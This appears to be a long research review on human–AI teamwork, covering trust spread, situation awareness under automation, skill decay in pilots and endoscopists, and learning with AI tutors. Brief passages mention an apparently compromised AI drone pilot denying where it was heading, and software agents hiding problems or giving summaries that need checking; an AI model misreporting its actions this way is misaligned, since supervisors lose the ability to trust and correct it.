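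Ju and Aral's experiment does not show whether a fluent AI would have solved the drone teams' problems. A fluent pilot would understand ambiguous messages, and its teammates would not need a template, but it would still have to know what the photographer needs and send it in time. Both partners in the experiment could see the whole workspace, so they had little need to send each other information unprompted. The extra messages may have been mostly instructions. The pairs also had no third member whose habits could change, so the experiment cannot show entrainment across a larger team.

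### How trust and distrust spread

In a larger team, people also learn about an AI from their teammates. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams in which a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Opinions spread more easily when people trusted the teammate sharing them. Interviews can show how people explain changes in their trust, but they cannot establish how often trust changes or by how much.

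Such influence can improve calibration or make it worse. In the cyber-attack, a navigator who sees the drone heading for the threat can save the mission by persuading the photographer to distrust the pilot. But a respected colleague may dismiss a good AI because of one memorable mistake, and people who believe her will under-rely on the AI without having seen it fail. They are judging whether she is trustworthy, not whether she knows how often the AI is right.

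Teammates who talk to each other may still end up trusting an AI to different degrees. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (*Human Factors*, 2026), Renata and Lee simulated team members who take turns using an automated system, learn from their own experience and talk to each other. The simulated members' trust did not converge, which was consistent with data from human participants. Small early differences could lead to very different levels of trust later. Renata and Lee argue that researchers have assumed trust converges on the basis of studies lasting only hours or days.

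For example, suppose two astronauts start with the same opinion of a system, and it fails the first time one of them uses it. She may then avoid it and miss its later successes, while her colleague sees them and comes to trust it more. Talking might bring their opinions closer, but each may give more weight to what they saw themselves. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefings or a shared display of the system's performance, so that everyone judges it on the same evidence. This matters most on long missions such as deep-space flights, where one person may end up checking everything the system does while another checks nothing.

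## Do people lose track of the situation when an AI acts for them?

People often lose track of the situation when an AI acts for them, because they watch less closely, make fewer decisions and get less feedback. But automation may improve their awareness if it takes over work that was keeping them too busy to look around.

### How people fall out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" when they see what is happening, decide what to do and see the result. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) defines being out of the loop as losing at least one of the three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension or projection.

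Watching less closely mainly damages perception. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports an analysis of awareness errors in 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common was a failure to monitor, usually because another task had distracted the pilot. Gawron's example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

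Pilots can also stop paying attention when nothing distracts them. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler, who interrupted pilots during simulated approaches to ask what they were thinking about. When the automation did more and the pilots didn't have to interact with it, they thought more often about unrelated things and less about the rest of the flight. This damages projection, because a pilot may know her altitude without having worked out what she must do next.

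People can understand a situation less well when a machine makes the decisions, even if they keep watching. An operator who only approves a computer's actions does not have to work out what the situation requires. Gouraud and colleagues report that air traffic controllers were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft when they passively watched recorded traffic.

People may keep better track of the situation if they still make even one decision themselves. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots had to find and shoot at targets while also steering and monitoring by hand. They responded faster in the monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the firing to them than when it also fired. If automation helped only by reducing work, they should have been faster with full automation.

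Even an attentive person can miss a problem when automation gives no feedback about it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 in which one engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot failed. The jet then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side.

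Feedback can also be ambiguous. Gouraud and colleagues attribute the 1992 crash of an Airbus near Strasbourg to the pilots choosing the wrong units for the descent, which made it far too steep. The display showed the number without the unit, which appeared only on the selection button. The pilots could see the number but misunderstood it, so the failure was one of comprehension rather than perception. Gawron cites the same crash as an example of pilots trusting automation too much. Both explanations may be partly right, but warning pilots against complacency would not have made the display less ambiguous.

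### A navigation aid that fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether people who have lost awareness respond more slowly when automation fails. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and gave participants different amounts of control over the decisions. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

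People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including boredom, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely.

This result supports the passenger example but does not rule out the other causes. People who make fewer decisions usually have less reason to look at the information, so passive processing and poor monitoring tend to occur together. The experiment also concerns the first moments after a failure, when a slow decision matters much more to a pilot near the ground than to someone planning tomorrow's deliveries.

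### More automation, worse failures

Automation can take over different parts of a task. When a website goes down, for example, an AI could collect the error messages, diagnose the cause, choose a fix or apply it. The *degree of automation* is higher if the AI does more of these steps, does later ones, or needs less approval from an engineer.

More automation usually improves performance while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

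The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, and also by how well people performed with them. It then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three versions, which makes three pairs. If people perform better with every increase in automation, tau is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. If one pair is in the opposite order, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. If performance gets worse with every increase, tau is −1. These were the averages:

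| | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 | 12 |

Endsley and Kiris's experiment fits the pattern well, with a tau of −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. But tau measures only how consistently people did better or worse, so a small difference can produce the same value as a large one.

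The evidence on awareness is less consistent than the average suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The meta-analysis also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as evidence of low awareness. But people who trust the AI's judgment more than their own can make such a mistake while knowing what is going on.

The trade-off appeared to be much sharper when automation chose actions than when it only analysed information. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, the average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This would make sense if people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do. However, judging by the values for the individual experiments, the −0.90 comes from only two of them, both by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis.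 Extra care seems reasonable when automation chooses actions, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule.

More automation can still be the better choice despite this trade-off. Suppose automation saves a shipping company $50 per voyage, but each failure causes $100,000 more damage with an unprepared crew than with an alert one. The company still gains on average if the automation fails less than once in 2,000 voyages. If a failure could sink a ship, the company would need to consider that risk as well as its average costs.

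*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", a newer version of Bainbridge's warning, in which people become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as a system becomes more capable and reliable. Reliability is different from degree of automation, though. An AI that diagnoses and repairs faults is more automated than one that only diagnoses them, but it may be much less reliable.

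### A dispute over nuclear operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. The operators carried out procedures using a computer system that had a manual version and three degrees of automation.

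More automation did not significantly harm the operators' response to faults, and their measured awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues object that the automation never failed. The fault was in a valve, and the computer system that helped operators deal with it kept working, so better help would be expected to make people better at handling the fault. They also argue that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were. For example, an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

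The objection about the valve is convincing, because the lumberjack effect concerns the loss of help that people have come to depend on. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is still useful, because in a real emergency the plant may fail while the automation keeps working, and operators may then need more automation. Designers have to consider failures of the plant as well as failures of the automation.

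The operators' ratings also cast doubt on the conclusion that there was no trade-off. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but the performance measures did not show them. The operators might have misjudged their own experience, or the experiment might have had too few crews to detect a difference in performance.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that simple experiments cannot predict. They prefer to build knowledge from observations of complex work. Their argument is a good reason not to apply results from students directly to a control room, but it also makes it harder to apply results from one control room to another workplace, let alone to people working with AI agents.

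### When automation frees attention

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 students. The students had to eliminate coloured boxes of different sizes before the boxes reached a deadline at the centre of a screen. They could not eliminate every box, so they had to decide which mattered most. Depending on the level, the computer helped to propose strategies, choose between them or carry them out.

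The researchers ran four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation stopped three times for a minute each, and the student had to manage alone. In the other two, the researchers measured the student's awareness with three SAGAT freezes.

The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies, perhaps because they had to think about its proposals as well as their own. They let the most boxes reach the deadline when they worked entirely by hand, so a person can be involved in every step and still miss things because there is too much to do.

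*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same two researchers, reports that students were more aware of the situation when the computer chose between the options, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect would predict. The students may have used the attention they saved to watch the screen. They recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Better awareness did not guarantee a better recovery, possibly because people also need to be used to doing the task. The comparisons are rough because the study had only 30 students and ten levels of automation.

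Railway signallers, who control the movement of trains, seem to adjust how closely they watch automation. *Understanding Is Key*, a field study, found that they monitored actively when they thought they might soon have to make a decision, and more passively when things were quiet. This is a sensible way to save effort if signallers can tell when trouble is coming, but it does not help if the automation makes a mistake during a quiet period. The researchers could not tell how much attention signallers paid during passive monitoring, and those working in similar conditions varied considerably.

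Automation can also help when work gets harder. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people doing a complex control task felt less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions. Their performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation, but this does not show that they would manage well without it.

Some people don't use the spare attention to watch more closely. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had people steer a simulated trading vessel along routes in the Baltic Sea, by hand or with an autopilot, and stopped several times to test their awareness. The autopilot and a high workload each reduced awareness, and their effects added up. If the autopilot had mainly helped by freeing overloaded people's attention, it should have reduced awareness less, or even improved it, when they were busy.

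Automation therefore improves people's awareness only if they were overloaded and use the time it frees to monitor the situation. If they were already coping, it may just give them less reason to pay attention.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

In a partly automated car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises it. A driver who no longer has to steer may have more time to notice a child near the road, but may also have more time to read messages on a phone.

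A review by Martens, Stanton and colleagues (2014) found that automation can improve drivers' awareness if they watch the road, but reduces it if they do something else. A single average for automated driving could hide both effects. Automation may also seem helpful in an experiment that tells drivers to look for hazards, while the same drivers might pick up a phone on their way home from work.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings across studies on whether drivers look away from the road more when the system is on, with some studies finding a marked increase. Studies also disagree about workload, which some found to be about as high as in manual driving. Drivers may find it tiring to watch a car that rarely requires them to intervene.

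Drivers may also feel more aware than they are. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which people drove about six kilometres with and without automation. They rated their awareness higher when the car was driving, but the researchers, who also measured responses to hazards, warn that automation raises serious concerns about driver performance and safety. Like SART scores, these ratings are weak evidence that drivers could take over.

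A six-kilometre drive takes about six minutes at 60 kilometres per hour, which is too short to show how drivers change as they get used to a system. A new owner may watch closely because she does not know what the car will do. After it has managed the same commute 50 times, she may start looking away, and for longer each time nothing bad happens. Or she may learn that the car handles one junction badly and pay more attention there. To tell these changes apart, researchers need to record the same drivers' glances in their first days with the car and again several weeks later. They also need to record where the car is when drivers look away, because a long glance at a phone is more dangerous at a busy junction than on an empty road.

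### People who supervise software agents

An AI agent can work on a piece of software for hours and change more than its supervisor has time to read. Unlike a pilot, she can usually stop and read what the agent has done before anyone uses the software. She can regain the awareness she lost this way, although it takes time. She doesn't have this advantage if the agent can delete customers' data or change a live website.

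The causes of the out-of-the-loop problem apply to her too. She may stop reading the agent's messages because most of them are routine. If the agent chooses the design, she can approve every change without understanding why the program works. The agent may also hide a problem by working around it, as the autopilot did with the failing engine. If a database keeps failing and the agent repeats each request until it succeeds, the software may seem fine until the database stops responding altogether.

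Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI makes the known problems of automation worse without changing their basic structure. An AI writing assistant, for example, may decide when to stop searching the web, and recheck its own wording when its confidence is low. Each step involves decisions that the user may not see, so more steps leave the user with more to reconstruct when the final result is wrong. They present this as a framework for research and design, not as a tested theory of how people behave.

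Their argument is persuasive, but unlike with an autopilot, the supervisor can ask an agent built on a language model what it has done and why. An accurate and complete answer can restore some of the missing feedback. During the cyber-attack in the drone experiments, the supposed AI pilot denied where it was going, so its teammates had to check the drone's actual position. A developer may likewise need to check the changed files and not just the agent's summary of them.

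Supervising several agents makes this harder. Suppose Leila can carefully read 500 lines of changed code per hour, and each agent produces 400. The share of the changes that she can read, up to a maximum of 100%, is

500 ÷ (400 × number of agents)

She can read everything one agent writes, 63% of what two write and 25% of what five write. If she reads a random quarter of the changes, she has at most a 25% chance of catching any particular error, because she may not recognise it when she sees it. These figures leave out the time she needs to remember what each agent was doing when she switches between them.

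Leila can do better by reading the riskiest changes first, such as those that affect payments or passwords. But she needs to understand the whole project to know which changes are risky, and she may lose that understanding if she reads only fragments. She could ask the agents to choose for her, but then she would depend on them to recognise their own most dangerous mistakes.

With five agents, Leila can no longer check every action before it takes effect. The National Academies' committee calls this being "on the loop". People in this position may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves, but they are not expected to prevent every error. Leila therefore needs to know which agents are in trouble, what each is allowed to change and whether she can undo it. If tasks move back and forth between her and the agents, she also has to keep track of who is responsible for what. Otherwise,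 she may assume that an agent has tested a change while the agent leaves the testing to her.

Researchers can use freeze probes here too, asking Leila which files have changed, why a test is failing and what each agent will do next. If they repeat this with one, two and five agents, they can find out whether she loses track gradually or suddenly. They could not learn this just from the number of lines she has read, because she may read every line and still not understand how the changes fit together.

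## Do experienced people lose skills they already have?

Experienced people lose skills they stop using, and they usually lose the thinking parts of a job faster than the physical parts. There is much less evidence that working with an AI causes such a loss. When doctors in Poland worked without AI, they found fewer precancerous growths than they had before they began using it on other days, but two later studies in other countries found no decline.

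### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. It measured the loss as an effect size, *d*, which is the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). The average *d* was −0.01 immediately after training and −1.4 after more than a year without practice. For example, if trainees averaged 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, a *d* of −1.4 would mean their average had fallen to 80 − 1.4 × 10 = 66 points after that time.

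Skills declined less in physical tasks than in cognitive ones, and less in tasks that require speed than in those that require accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay in tasks that demand more thinking. Decay was also greater in tasks made up of separate steps, such as starting an engine, than in continuous tasks such as steering. A pilot who drifts off course can see the error and correct it, but she may get no reminder of a step she has forgotten.

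It is harder to say how quickly an expert's skills fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps.

Pilots show the same difference between physical and cognitive skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental arithmetic and picturing where the aircraft was.

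### Using automation is different from not practising

The pilots in the 1971 experiment did not fly at all for four months, while airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues point out that airline pilots can therefore keep practising in two ways. They can occasionally switch the automation off, and they are supposed to check what it does. For example, when the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew should make their own rough estimate.

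Which skills people practise when they check an AI's work depends on how they check it. Suppose an AI flags risky clauses in contracts for a lawyer. If she reads each contract and lists the risky clauses herself before looking at the flags, she practises finding them. If she reads only the flagged clauses, she still practises judging them but no longer practises finding them. After two years she could be better at judging risky clauses but worse at finding them, even though she has handled as many contracts as before. Years of experience are therefore a poor guide to which skills someone still has.

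### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. Eleven of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills. Only two also switched off the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

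The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand, with or without the flight director, and from 1 of 48 on autopilot. This difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

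The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
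| Fly the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

All but one of the pilots made at least one of these errors. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it to the wrong altitude, including all five who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed so much that they set off the warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Eight pilots solved the problem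 after at most two warnings, but the others had between four and 13. On a real flight, the copilot might have caught some of these mistakes, but the one in the experiment had been told not to point anything out.

The experiment cannot prove that the pilots had lost skills, because the researchers had not tested them earlier and had no comparison group. Forgetting is a likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots had trained extensively with radio beacons and none still practised with them. It is a weaker explanation for their trouble with failed instruments, because three pilots did not recall much training in handling such failures, and those who still practised did no better than the rest. Some may never have been good at it.

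Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their thoughts drift. But an easily distracted pilot might do badly in such a test even after years of following the automation closely.

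### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, mainly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

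Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the system was on for some days and off for others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

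- Before = 226 ÷ 795 = 28.4%
- After = 145 ÷ 648 = 22.4%
- Difference = 22.4% − 28.4% = −6.0 percentage points

The standard error of this difference, which shows how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, either side of the difference. The drop is therefore unlikely to be chance alone, but it could be quite small or very large.

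A drop of six points means that endoscopists found growths in about a fifth fewer patients. However, they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before (0.063 per examination, compared with 0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six. They may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a decline in finding them.

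### Could something else explain the drop?

Detection rates also depend on who the patients are. The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting a growth were 31% lower in the later period, almost the same drop as without the adjustment. They could not adjust for everything, however, and did not know, for example, why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

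The centres also took more people from their waiting lists after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up room. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. People who had been waiting may have had fewer growths, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each endoscopist spent looking.

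The results of the examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, endoscopists using AI found growths in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. This is 3.1 percentage points below the rate before AI (95% confidence interval −7.5 to +1.4). Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points.

Two explanations fit these figures. The patients may have been similar throughout, while the endoscopists became six percentage points worse without AI and the AI made up for three of those points. Or the endoscopists may have been as good as ever, but detection without AI fell by six points because growths were less common among the later patients. The AI would then have added three points. Either way, detection would be about 22% without AI and 25% with it. Data from comparable centres that did not introduce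 AI could have shown which explanation is right, but the study included no such centres.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that it may also bias the randomised trials. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same endoscopists with and without AI will exaggerate how much the AI helps. This is possible, but it assumes that the drop in Poland was a real loss of ability.

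The drop also varied greatly between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in examinations without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the rate fell more at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it does not easily explain why it fell at all four centres, because nobody had chosen them for their high rates.

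### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists probably did not get worse from lack of practice. They performed 648 examinations without AI in the later period, not many fewer than the 795 before, and the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

The Polish endoscopists more likely searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI, and another in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. But these experiments tested people who had AI or expected to have it. The Polish endoscopists could see when the AI was off, so the habit of searching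 less carefully would have had to carry over from when it was on.

In one of several letters to the journal about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the result may show "skill reallocation" rather than harm. If an AI reliably points out growths, endoscopists may spend less effort spotting them and more on examining the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each growth. They conclude that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

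This is a sensible distinction, but the study gives no evidence that the endoscopists improved at anything else. If they had examined more of the bowel lining, they should also have found more growths without AI. A skill that endoscopists use only when they have AI does not help patients examined without it.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that endoscopists may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. They also worry about serrated lesions, growths that look different from adenomas and that the study did not count in its detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss might be greater for these growths because they are harder to spot, but nobody has tested this.

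Budzyń and Romańczyk first told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". In the later reply, they and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for better studies to test whether the effect is real. This more cautious view fits the evidence better.

They also write that too much automation has similarly weakened pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues, however, found only some rustiness in those skills and much bigger problems with cognitive ones. Searching for growths differs from both kinds of task because it depends on sustained visual attention, so results from pilots may be a poor guide to it.

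### Two later studies found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it in similar patients. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced it continued to improve, while the others did not change significantly.

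This is reassuring, but three years is long enough for people to improve through experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggest a different danger, that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. They base this on the Japanese results, in which endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argue that these cancers, which averaged about two centimetres across, were too large for AI to have made much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured.

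That is plausible, but it also weakens their own study. If patients in the rooms without AI were more likely to have growths, and this difference increased over the three years, detection could have stayed high even if the endoscopists had become less careful.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same endoscopists in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Between the first and last phases, three of them got worse and three got better.

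The overall change in the Norwegian study was −1.1 percentage points, with an unadjusted 95% confidence interval from about −4.9 to +2.7. This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the six-point drop in Poland, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may disappear once people stop using it. That would look more like a temporary lapse in attention than a lost skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those. And since AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, they may never have relied on it enough to get worse without it.

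Together, the three studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to have a large, lasting loss of skill. They do not establish whether endoscopists search less carefully while they are alternating between examinations with and without AI.

### Worries, mistakes and lost skills

People often discuss deskilling using evidence that does not measure skill. In a survey reported by AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of 124 American endoscopists worried about relying too much on AI. The concern is fairly common, but worry may make some endoscopists search more carefully, while others may have become worse without noticing.

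Mistakes people make while using AI don't prove that they have lost skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians despite their training in how to use such systems. They relied too much on the AI, but they might have diagnosed the same patients correctly without it.

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The review relies on the Polish study for evidence that people lose unaided skill. It does not include the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which further weaken the case for a lasting loss.

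None of this shows that professionals in other fields will keep their skills. An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the camera, looks at the screen and decides what to remove. An AI agent that writes software or prepares a company's accounts can take over the whole task, which leaves the person much less practice. Office work also relies almost entirely on cognitive skills, the kind that faded fastest in pilots. The findings on pilots suggest, but don't show, that a programmer who has let agents find her bugs for two years may type as fast as ever but struggle to trace a fault through a large program.

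## Do people learn less when they work with an AI?

People tend to learn less from a task when an AI gives them the answers, but they can learn as much or more when it explains things to them. Nearly all the experiments gave one person a chatbot to consult, and most tested people within minutes, so the results are only a rough guide to what people learn when they work with an AI team member.

### Why help can get in the way of learning

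Suppose Nina is learning to write spreadsheet formulas. Working alone, she tries to remember a formula, gets an error, finds out what she did wrong and tries again. Remembering the formula makes it easier to recall next time, and correcting the error teaches her what to look for when another formula fails. She also learns that she can solve such problems if she keeps going. If an AI writes the formula, she gets a better spreadsheet sooner but doesn't practise remembering formulas, correcting errors or persisting when she gets stuck.

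*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that people build skill partly by doing the effortful work in a task, so an assistant that takes over that work also takes away chances to learn. Bainbridge made much the same argument about plant operators.

But some effort teaches people very little. Nina could spend an hour looking for a missing bracket. If an AI found it in a minute, she would have 59 minutes to practise something more useful. Whether she learns more or less with the AI depends on which effort it saves her and what she does with the time.

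### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI tutors with ordinary practice in a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

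| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a 17% drop would take a pupil from 60 marks to about 50.

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes. GPT Tutor was more accurate because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. The two tutors therefore differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers, so the trial cannot show how much each difference mattered. Today's chatbots seldom get school maths wrong, so pupils would copy fewer mistakes but also have less reason to check the answers.

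GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but pupils who used it learned no more than those who used textbooks, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. Pupils also misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than pupils without AI.

### Developers learning a new library

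In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without an AI chatbot. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. The chatbot could see their code and write a complete solution if they asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

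Anthropic's summary of the study gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a slightly smaller but still large difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be why the score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

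Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
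| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
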